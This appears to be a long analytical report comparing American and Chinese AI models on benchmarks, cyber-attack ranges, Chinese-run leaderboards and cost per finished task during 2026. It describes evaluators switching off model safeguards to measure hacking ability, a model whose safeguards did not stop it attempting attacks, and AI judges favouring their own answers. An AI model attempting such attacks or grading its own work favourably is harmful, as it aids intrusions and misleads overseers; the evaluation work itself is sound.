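Some tests with long assignments also prevent mistakes from compounding. In AA-Briefcase, the test of multi-week office projects, a model can take up to 500 turns on each of the 91 tasks. But each task is run separately, and the model doesn't see its earlier submissions. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis may give every model the same files to build on. This makes the comparison fairer, but a model can still do well on third-week tasks even if its first-week mistakes would have ruined the project.

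### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so GPT-5 itself would usually spend less time on a task of that length.

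To find the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. The logarithm of *t* replaces question difficulty. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success.

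The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 to 228 in January. Because the tasks are self-contained, a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project could do in that time.

METR has published few comparisons with Chinese models. It added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen models in June, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. After its mid-2025 tests, METR judged that the latest DeepSeek models were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024, a lag of more than half a year.

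Between then and May 2026, METR added eight more American models but no Chinese ones after Kimi K2 Thinking, so its list can't show how far Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 trails. One difficulty is that METR has to find a hosting company that runs an open-weight model correctly and keeps no record of the private tasks.

The measure has also reached its upper limit. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was finding capabilities relevant to AI research harder to measure.

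*louismegatron's shortform* uses the older data to argue that the gap is easy to close, calculating that Chinese models could match the horizons of their American rivals by trying each task twice. If an American model succeeds half the time, a Chinese model needs only about a 29% chance per attempt to match it with two independent attempts. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* repeats the calculation with one exception, Kimi K2 Thinking, which could not match Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level with two attempts.

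In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task appear far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. One attempt then solves 50% of the tasks, and a second raises this only to 58%, compared with 75% if the attempts were independent. Someone also has to recognize which attempt worked. That is easy if a program can check the answer, but it may be slow for a long report or a redesigned system.

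Horizons are also hard to compare because a tenfold increase in the time tasks take humans doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with task length. Difficulty barely changed for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An American model with ten times the horizon of a Chinese one could have a modest lead or a very large one, depending on how long the two horizons are.

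The flat stretch is also evidence against simple compounding, at least for short tasks. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones. Fithian's curve implies a much smaller drop.

### Short and long hacking tasks

Government tests of hacking ability provide the best-controlled comparison of short and long tasks, because the same evaluator runs American and Chinese models on tasks in one field with a fixed token limit. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published such a comparison in July 2026, covering two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

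The shorter part had 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill. They had four levels of difficulty, from problems for people with a technical background but little security experience to problems for specialists with at least ten years of it. Models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older, and kept up with them at all four levels. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

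The longer part used *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on the long task, outside the institute's headline range of four to seven months.

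Both Chinese models were further behind on the long task than on the short ones. In *Import AI 465*, Clark connects this with a suspicion that open-weight models can look strong but generalize less well than closed ones. UK AISI is more cautious. It had far fewer ranges than short tasks, and it couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skills for one step or because it was bad at sustaining a long plan.

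GLM-5.2's progress looks more like the first explanation. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. If it had been a little less reliable at every step, I would expect it to have fallen behind gradually from the start.

### Kimi K3 against the best American models

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two best American models had done so six and seven times out of ten.

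Ten attempts are few, but probably enough to show that K3 was behind. If K3 were really as good as the model with seven completions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For the model with six, the figure is about 6%. K3 also clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average.

The single completion gives another rough check on the compounding model. A constant success rate of 93% per step would produce one completion in ten over 32 steps, but the average run would complete only about 12 steps. K3 averaged 17. It may have been good at the early steps and weak at some later ones, although with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

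ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage from a known software flaw to a working attack. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24% but far below the American average that Shen reported. K3 reached the most serious stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average, so the overall scores understate the difference at that stage.

### What the test conditions left out

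The 100-million-token limit could have held back models that use many tokens. For the short tasks, UK AISI checked this by raising the limit to 50 million tokens per task on a larger set of 96 tasks, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones. That check doesn't cover the long ranges, where a model is more likely to run out of tokens.

UK AISI also did little to adapt its setup to the open-weight models, which it thinks probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. A better harness might help especially on long tasks, for example by managing the model's memory, so part of the extra lag on the range could come from the setup.

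In the joint test, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which normally block many hacking requests. K3's own safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks. Switching off the safeguards makes sense for measuring what the models can do, but ordinary customers can't use the American models without them. A weaker model that accepts a task may be more useful to those customers, or more dangerous if misused, than a stronger one that refuses.

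The institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability uses only ExploitBench results, so the direct results on the two tests are stronger evidence than K3's place on the chart of national trends. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a completed run doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

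### The December test

Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better on a new set of ranges, three simulated networks with stronger security than before. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the October model performed about as well on them as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that both models ran in the same setup, with Mythos 5's safeguards off and Kimi as released.

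On one range, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model finished the hardest range. Ten attempts per model are far too few to prove that the two perform equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate is about 7% to 65% for Kimi and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5.

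Kimi matched a model from June, which means it was at least about four months behind on long attacks. If the lag was only four months, the extra lag on long tasks that UK AISI found in July had disappeared, at least for Moonshot's models. But if Claude Mythos Preview, from April, would have done equally well on the new ranges, the lag was more than six months. UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" and notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

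Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability shows a longer lag. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index. But Anthropic's internal exploit test shows how quickly an ability can spread. GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on that test. In the passage that Willison quotes, neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Opus 4.6 ever succeeded on those tasks.

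| Test | Chinese model | American models it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months | UK AISI |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | UK AISI |
| 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months | UK AISI |
| 32-step network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | UK AISI |
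| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months or more | UK AISI |

### Long work where Chinese models keep up

Kimi K3 had no visible lag in programming graphics chips (GPUs), a demanding field. KernelBench tests whether a model can write fast kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's calculations on these chips. scaling01 puts K3 at the frontier on this benchmark, alongside Claude Fable 5. The skill is useful because AI researchers need efficient kernels to test new designs cheaply.

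Moonshot has also described much longer projects. According to Clark, K3 built a small compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a GPU. Programs compiled with it ran at least as fast as those from two established tools on the tasks it supports. In another project, K3 designed and checked a chip for running a tiny AI model in a single 48-hour run without human help. Both projects are impressive, but Moonshot chose them, and they can't show which country is ahead unless American models attempt them too. Clark also notes that Moonshot doesn't mention using any of this work in production.

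Chinese models also did well on some of the office work in Surge AI's tests. GLM-5.3 nearly matched GPT-6.1 Sol. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max (20.3%) and Tencent's Hy4 Preview (18.3%) both beat GPT-6 Sol (17.1%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (16.9%), though neither of these US models was its developer's flagship.

Quick feedback may help explain why K3 did so well at writing GPU kernels. A model writing a kernel can check that the output is correct, measure the speed and try again many times, so an early mistake need not ruin the result. Kernels, like contest problems, also suit heavy training on similar tasks. But quick feedback is at most part of the explanation, since models can also run and check their code on Terminal-Bench-Science, where K3.1 Pro still finished far behind.

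## Does the answer depend on who writes the test and in what language?

American or British organizations produced nearly all the measurements described so far, and most of their tests are in English. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index as primarily English and text-based. GDP.pdf, its test of reading long documents, uses character-recognition software set to English. If a Chinese model were unusually good at reading Chinese contracts, that skill would not raise its score.

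Chinese organizations test many of the same models, so their rankings can show whether the American lead depends on where the tests come from.

### When a model does the grading

A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a business report is well argued, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. The judge either checks one submission against a list of criteria or picks the better of two. It may rate work too highly because the work resembles its own, and models from one company tend to share habits of phrasing and layout.

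In 2023, the Berkeley researchers behind Chatbot Arena compared AI judges with human voters to see whether the models favored their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and the researchers had too little data to confirm a general bias. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models favored their own summaries more strongly when training had made them better at recognizing their own writing. All these models are now very old.

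For AA-Briefcase, the test of multi-week office projects, Artificial Analysis divides the side-by-side comparisons equally among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with one judge per comparison. Suppose each judge picks its own family's work 60% of the time when two submissions are equally good. If Claude judged every comparison, a Claude model would gain about 70 Elo points over an equally good Chinese model. With the panel, it would gain about 23, because Claude judges only a third of the comparisons.

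The panel still favors American models, since all three judges are American and a Chinese model never gets the same help. If all three also preferred the style of American models, combining them would not cancel that preference, and the full 70 Elo points could remain. But on this test, 70 Elo points change the Intelligence Index by only about half a point, and the gap in October was 12 points.

AI graders are involved in at least 45% of the index by weight, so bias elsewhere could add to this. But grader bias is unlikely to explain most of the gap. More than 5 of the 12 points came from Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which use automatic checks. Another 3 came from HLE-Diamond, where the AI grader only decides whether an answer matches the key.

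### How Chinese evaluators rank the models

China has an official test series called Fangsheng. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run it since 2023. The December 2026 round covered more than 30 models and agents. According to IT之家's *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. MiniMax M4, the only Chinese model in the top ten, came tenth with 61.5 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max, which CAICT also listed among the better Chinese models, did not make the top ten.

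M4 did about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, but came only tenth overall. CAISI found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was close to the American models in science and mathematics but further behind on other work. Strikingly, institutes of both governments found this pattern, though they tested different models. The news report doesn't give the leaders' scores, the language of the questions or whether developers could have seen them, so the size of the gap CAICT found is unclear.

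SuperCLUE is an independent evaluator that focuses on Chinese-language ability. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max (61.61), Kimi K3.1 Pro (61.46) and Tencent's Hy4 (61.01) tied for first among Chinese models in November. The article gives no American scores. All 12 models in SuperCLUE's July ranking, which 快科技 also covered, were Chinese. A headline about a Chinese model topping SuperCLUE can therefore be accurate without showing how that model compares with American ones.

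SuperCLUE treats scores less than one point apart as tied, but a slightly larger lead may not mean much either. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% on agentic coding, up 15.38 points from their previous versions. Those figures are consistent with a test of 26 tasks, of which each model solved 15, four more than its previous version. Agentic coding had a weight of 25% in July. If the weight was the same in November, solving one more task would have added almost a full point to a model's total.

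SuperCLUE has also ranked the two countries' models together, but the available accounts are weak sources. The self-published article *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (天天值得买, 2026) puts ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro first among Chinese models in March, 0.95 points behind third-placed GPT-5.4. The anonymous blog post *2026 AI Large Language Model Providers* (2026) lists Gemini, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and a Gemini Flash model as the top four for May, ahead of three Chinese models.

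The *OpenCompass* (2026) platform belongs to Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains its own models. Its January ranking put Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview first, with models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba in the top ten, according to *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年*. Chinese models did better than GPT-5.2 on several measures of tool use. But OpenCompass ran GPT-5.2 at "high" effort, one step below its top setting, which may have lowered its scores.

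The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute, runs another platform, FlagEval. Without a 2026 ranking of the same flagship models, it can't add to this comparison.

### Does testing in Chinese close the gap?

Switching a test to Chinese can change both the language skill and the knowledge it requires. Translating a chemistry problem mainly tests how well the model reads and writes Chinese, because the chemistry stays the same. A question about Chinese law or literature also tests knowledge that may be rarer in an American model's training data. Rankings that combine both kinds of question can't show whether language skill or knowledge explains the gap between two models.

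*Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by a team at the University of Hong Kong and Xi'an Jiaotong University, tested 2025 models on hard reasoning problems in Chinese. GPT-5 scored 48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44, while the best Chinese models, Qwen 3 and Step R1-V-Mini, scored 28. Three people with backgrounds in olympiad training graded the answers, so AI judges can't have produced this gap. The models are more than a year old, but the American ones kept a large lead in difficult mathematics even when working in Chinese.

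The gap was much smaller on the same team's easier test, which combined images and reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 91 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro a score of 85 in *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*. Doubao tied with GPT-5's automatic mode and beat Claude 4 Opus. As on the English tests, scores were closer together near the maximum.

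The Chinese model Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro had the best score of 59 models on LLMEval-Fair, a test from the Chinese academic project LLMEval. The test draws on 220,000 graduate-level questions in 13 disciplines. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on got 91% of Doubao's score, though it wasn't Anthropic's strongest model of that generation. So even when Chinese academics test models from about the same period, the leading country depends on the test.

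A June 2026 analysis published by Huxiu concluded that Chinese models had basically caught up in everyday Chinese conversation and were sometimes more pleasant for local users. That is plausible, but it rests mostly on user reports. The analysis describes its account of opinion inside China as less certain, because private chat groups and companies' internal feedback are hard to see.

A better test would give every model the same questions in both languages and compare how much each score changes. Artificial Analysis already has suitable data in its Multilingual Index, which uses about 400 multiple-choice questions per language in 16 languages, including English and Chinese. If American models lost more points than Chinese ones when the questions switched to Chinese, language would be part of the explanation. With 400 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the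 test would reveal only fairly large effects. It also wouldn't cover long agentic tasks, where the current gaps are widest.

### Documents, images and video

Chinese models have some of their best results outside text, although much of the evidence is poor.

The evidence is strongest for video generation, because Arena's voters compare clips without knowing which model made them. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the video ranking in the top three in early September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By mid-November it had fallen to eighth, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh. 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) nevertheless had a headline that placed Chinese video models firmly in the top five. Chinese companies were clearly competitive, but by then they no longer had a model in the top three. Huxiu's June analysis also found Chinese models weaker at long professional videos, built-in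 sound and consistency between shots.

The Hong Kong team's *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* (2026) tested 28 models on four areas of image understanding, using original questions designed to prevent cheating. It found that basic recognition was mature across the field. International models had a clear advantage in logical reasoning, while several Chinese models ranked among the world's best overall and did well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings. A different panel of experts might have reached different results on aesthetic judgment, one of the four areas.

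Claims that Chinese models won outright are less well supported. Seekool's *Chinese Visual Models Benchmark* (2026), an anonymous summary, says models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot beat GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in key categories of SuperCLUE's February vision test. ITBear's *国产文生图模型首度登顶全球第一！ArtArk 斩获 SuperCLUE 榜首* (2026) announces in promotional language that a Chinese image generator took first place. These accounts are not good evidence for the results, though either result could be real.

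Huxiu considers Chinese models nearly level with American ones at reading documents. Its main example is a Reddit user's test on 1,000 documents, in which two versions of Qwen2.5-VL extracted about 75% of the information correctly, close to GPT-4o. The test supports the view that Qwen was good value for this work, but it can't show that Chinese models matched the American frontier, because GPT-4o was two years old by June 2026.

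### Do the rankings agree when the dates match?

The table pairs each Chinese ranking with a Western one from about the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Chinese ranking | Result | Western ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenCompass | Gemini 3 Pro first; four Chinese developers in top ten | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.2 first; best Chinese model 4 points behind |
| March | SuperCLUE | ByteDance's Seed 2.0 best Chinese model, behind at least three foreign ones | Arena, text | Claude Opus 4.6 first; ByteDance's Seed 2.0 best Chinese model |
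| May | SuperCLUE | US models in top four places; DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and Doubao next | Epoch AI | GPT-5.5 ahead of Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July and August | SuperCLUE, Chinese models only | Qwen3.8-Max 71.48, Kimi K3 70.68 | Arena, text | Claude Fable 5 first; Qwen3.8-Max 6th, Kimi K3 14th |
| November | SuperCLUE, Chinese scores only | Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 tied | Arena, text | Gemini 4 Carbon first; Kimi K3 best Chinese model, 22nd |
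| December | CAICT | Claude Fable 5.2 first; MiniMax M4 10th | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.2 first; M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro best Chinese models |

All four Chinese rankings that included foreign models put a foreign model first. The rankings also mostly agree on which Chinese models are strongest. In May, Epoch AI scored Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.7. The blog post lists them in the opposite order for SuperCLUE, but Epoch's 90% intervals for the two models overlap widely. Kimi K3 did especially well at coding in both SuperCLUE's July test and Arena's voting.

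The clearest disagreement came in November. SuperCLUE had Kimi K3.1 Pro tied for first among Chinese models, while Arena's text voters rated it at 1,482, below the older Kimi K3 at 1,488, according to IT之家. SuperCLUE and Arena measure different things, though, and six points is a small difference on Arena. Kimi K3, the top Chinese model on Arena, was 39 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, the same as the American lead in March.

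A comparison can change within a few weeks. IT之家 reported in August that Qwen3.8-Max had entered Arena's text ranking at 1,497, 10 points behind Fable 5. Four weeks later, Fable 5 was still at 1,507, but Qwen had fallen to 1,480, below Kimi K3. Early ratings are based on fewer votes, so a comparison made in a model's first week can make it look equal to a rival when it isn't.

When the dates match, Chinese and Western evaluators agree about which country leads overall. They may still disagree about the size of the lead, which can't be compared directly because SuperCLUE points, Elo points and index points are different units. The evaluations in each pair in the table also differ in language. SuperCLUE focuses on Chinese, Artificial Analysis focuses on English, and Arena's overall text ranking mixes languages.

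Some Chinese statements about parity also repeat Western measurements, so they don't independently confirm them. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) says the gap between the best models has essentially closed, and its evidence is Stanford HAI's 2.7% figure from Arena.

### What evaluators stand to gain

Government institutes have national interests, but it isn't obvious which result would serve them. An American agency might welcome a wide US lead as evidence that export controls work, or a narrow one as a reason for more funding. A Chinese institute could use a strong result to promote domestic companies, or a weak one to argue for more support. CAICT's ranking is still persuasive about who leads, because it gives first place to a foreign rival of the companies its ministry oversees.

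Companies that sell evaluations need attention and customers. Alter (2026), in *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”*, describes testing as a business in its own right and notes that Surge AI, which also labels data, released three workplace tests in little more than a month. A company that sells training data benefits when a test exposes weaknesses that more data might fix, so it has a reason to make tests hard but no clear reason to favor either country.

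Developers have the most direct conflict of interest when they write tests used to evaluate their own models. In *大模型榜单，能不能信？*, 雷晶 (2026) gives OpenAI's coding test HumanEval as an example. 雷晶 considers third-party evaluators such as SuperCLUE more neutral but notes that they set their own weights and scoring rules, often with limited openness. Universities have less at stake commercially, but their tests tend to change more slowly.

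Fixing the list of tests in advance, as CAISI did, stops an evaluator from dropping tests with unwelcome results, but it doesn't settle the dispute over CAISI's private tests. Publishing the methods matters just as much, because an evaluator could create or hide a sizeable gap by changing the harness while keeping the same questions. CAICT found that the same model's score on agentic tasks could differ by up to 14.5 points depending on the harness.

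Replication by an organization with different interests would be the strongest safeguard. Fudan's commentary suggests that reliable evaluation is one of the few areas where China, the United States and Europe could reach real agreement. CAICT and CAISI could make a first attempt without a treaty or access to secret questions, because Terminal-Bench-Science is public and graded automatically. Both could run the same American and Chinese models on it, publish their settings and transcripts, and see whether they find the same gap.

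## Which models cost less per finished task?

A buyer may accept a weaker model if it does the same job for less money. In June 2026 this favored Chinese models, because DeepSeek V4 Pro cost a few cents per task and American flagships cost about a dollar or more. By December, OpenAI was selling models that beat China's highest-scoring ones on the Intelligence Index and cost less per task.

### Why token prices mislead

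Developers usually charge different prices for three kinds of token: new input, cached input (text the provider has already processed and stored) and output, which includes the model's reasoning. With prices *P* per million tokens and token counts *n*, one attempt at a task costs

c = (n_new × P_new + n_cached × P_cached + n_out × P_out) / 1,000,000

If a share *p* of attempts succeed and someone spends *v* on checking each attempt, then

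cost per finished task = (c + v) / p

This formula holds for one try at each of many tasks. Retrying a single task until it works usually costs more than the formula gives, because repeated attempts aren't independent.

In this invented example, every kind of token from model A costs half as much as model B's, or less.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens: new input, cached input, output | $1.00, $0.10, $4.00 | $2.00, $0.20, $10.00 |
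| New input per attempt | 300,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
| Cached input per attempt | 4,000,000 tokens | 1,500,000 tokens |
| Output per attempt | 100,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens |
| Cost per attempt | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| Success rate | 40% | 60% |
| Cost per finished task | $2.75 | $1.67 |

A finished task costs 65% more with model A because A uses more tokens and fails more often. If checking each attempt takes $2 of someone's time, the cost per finished task rises to $7.75 with A and $5.00 with the other model.

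Cached input matters so much because an agent resends the history of its work to the model at every step. According to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, M4 read 13.9 billion tokens during the Intelligence Index tests and wrote 143 million, a ratio of about 97 to 1. Its output was twice the median for comparable models, but would cost only about $440 at $3.10 per million tokens. The input would cost about $11,100 at the full price of $0.80 per million. If 90% of the input came from the cache, at $0.05 per million, its cost would fall by 84%.

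Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task for each model. It divides the cost of each benchmark by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the index's weights. For cached input, it uses live measurements of each model's typical cache-hit rate. The figure includes failed tasks, so it is a cost per attempt. Converting it to a cost per success would make weaker models look more expensive, but the index score can't serve as the success rate because part of it comes from Elo ratings.

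### DeepSeek against a matched American model

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model left after CAISI removed US models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Filtering by token price may have excluded US models that were cheap per task because they needed few tokens.

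CAISI then compared the two models' costs on tasks that both had solved, because a model could otherwise look expensive just for solving harder tasks that took more tokens. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53% less than the other model's to 41% more.

The comparison leaves out money spent on failures. That probably matters little on the mathematics and science questions, which both models mostly got right. But each model solved only about a third of the hacking challenges, so most of the money spent on those could have gone to failed attempts. CAISI also left out both of its private tests, because its method couldn't handle PortBench's partial credit and GPT-5.4 mini had no ARC-AGI-2 score.

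The token prices help explain why neither model was always cheaper.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

At these prices, reading a new 100,000-token document and writing a 1,000-token answer costs about 18 cents with DeepSeek and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent run that uses 20,000 tokens of new input, 500,000 of cached input and 10,000 of output costs about 8 cents with DeepSeek and 10 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

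CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's earlier models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one US model performed similarly to DeepSeek V3.1 and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. That average isn't directly comparable with the later result, which is a range over seven benchmarks, but DeepSeek seems to have become more competitive on cost within eight months. The later result is more credible because it went against the US government's earlier message that DeepSeek was weaker and more expensive.

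### What the hacking tests cost

UK AISI found much larger savings in its July 2026 tests of hacking ability. A 100-million-token run on one of its simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are costs per run rather than per finished task, though, and DeepSeek didn't get as far through the attack as the Claude models.

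UK AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Because no attempts failed, the cost per attempt on these tasks equals the cost per finished task.

| Models compared | Closed US model | Open-weight Chinese model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

The choice of American model probably explains much of the difference between UK AISI's 45-fold saving and CAISI's modest one. UK AISI used Opus 4.5, a flagship, while CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model it had chosen partly for its low token prices. DeepSeek had apparently also cut its prices since CAISI's evaluation. At the earlier prices, 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if all of them were cached input.

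UK AISI based its figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it cautions that the real computing costs may differ.

### How the advantage changed during 2026

When Artificial Analysis introduced its cost-per-task measure in June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78. GPT-5.5 therefore cost about 25 times as much per task as DeepSeek for 11 more points, and Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 45 times as much for 12 more.

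American developers cut costs sharply in July. Among models that scored 51, GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest, at $0.32 per task. Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the same score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26. Kimi K3 scored 57 and cost $0.94 per task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 59 and cost $1.04.

Chinese developers soon had the cheapest models again. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash on 31 July. Using Artificial Analysis' chart, Willison (2026) estimated that it cost about $0.028 per task and scored 50, one point below Luna at less than a seventh of the cost. In August, Z.ai's small model scored 57 at $0.09 per task, the highest score among 173 models in its price class, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

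The table shows costs under version 5 of the index. Models ran at maximum effort unless marked otherwise, although 虎嗅网 doesn't state the setting for its figures.

| Model | Country | Score | Cost per task | Source for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 58 | $10.04 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | US | 57 | $1.01 | 虎嗅网 |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 57 | $6.24 | Artificial Analysis |
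| GPT-6.1 Sol | US | 55 | $1.27 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | US | 51 | $0.96 | Artificial Analysis |
| MiniMax M4 | China | 47 | $1.74 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 47 | $3.68 | IT之家 |
| GLM-5.4 | China | 42 | $5.08 | 虎嗅网 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | US | 35 | $0.98 | Artificial Analysis |

虎嗅网 compared GPT-6.2 Sol with GLM-5.4 to argue that China had almost lost its price advantage. Its figure for GPT-6.1 Terra matches the one Artificial Analysis published in October. The $1.01 figure for GPT-6.2 Sol is plausible, since the previous version cost $1.27.

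The reported $5.08 for GLM-5.4 is believable, though it looks high next to Z.ai's prices of $1.40 per million tokens of new input and $4.40 per million for output, according to *GLM 5.4* (2026), a page on the price tracker ModelIndex.ai. Z.ai also charges $0.26 per million tokens of cached input, about five times MiniMax's price. If GLM-5.4 used as many tokens as M4 and both models got 90% to 95% of their input from the cache, adjusting M4's $1.74 for Z.ai's higher prices would give a cost of about $4.65 to $5.28.

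Readers can't tell whether a developer raised its prices by comparing costs from different versions of the index. GLM-5.3 had the same input and output prices as GLM-5.4 but cost $0.68 per task in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. The cost per task probably rose mainly because version 5 of the index gives more weight to long, expensive tasks, though GLM-5.4 may also use more tokens.

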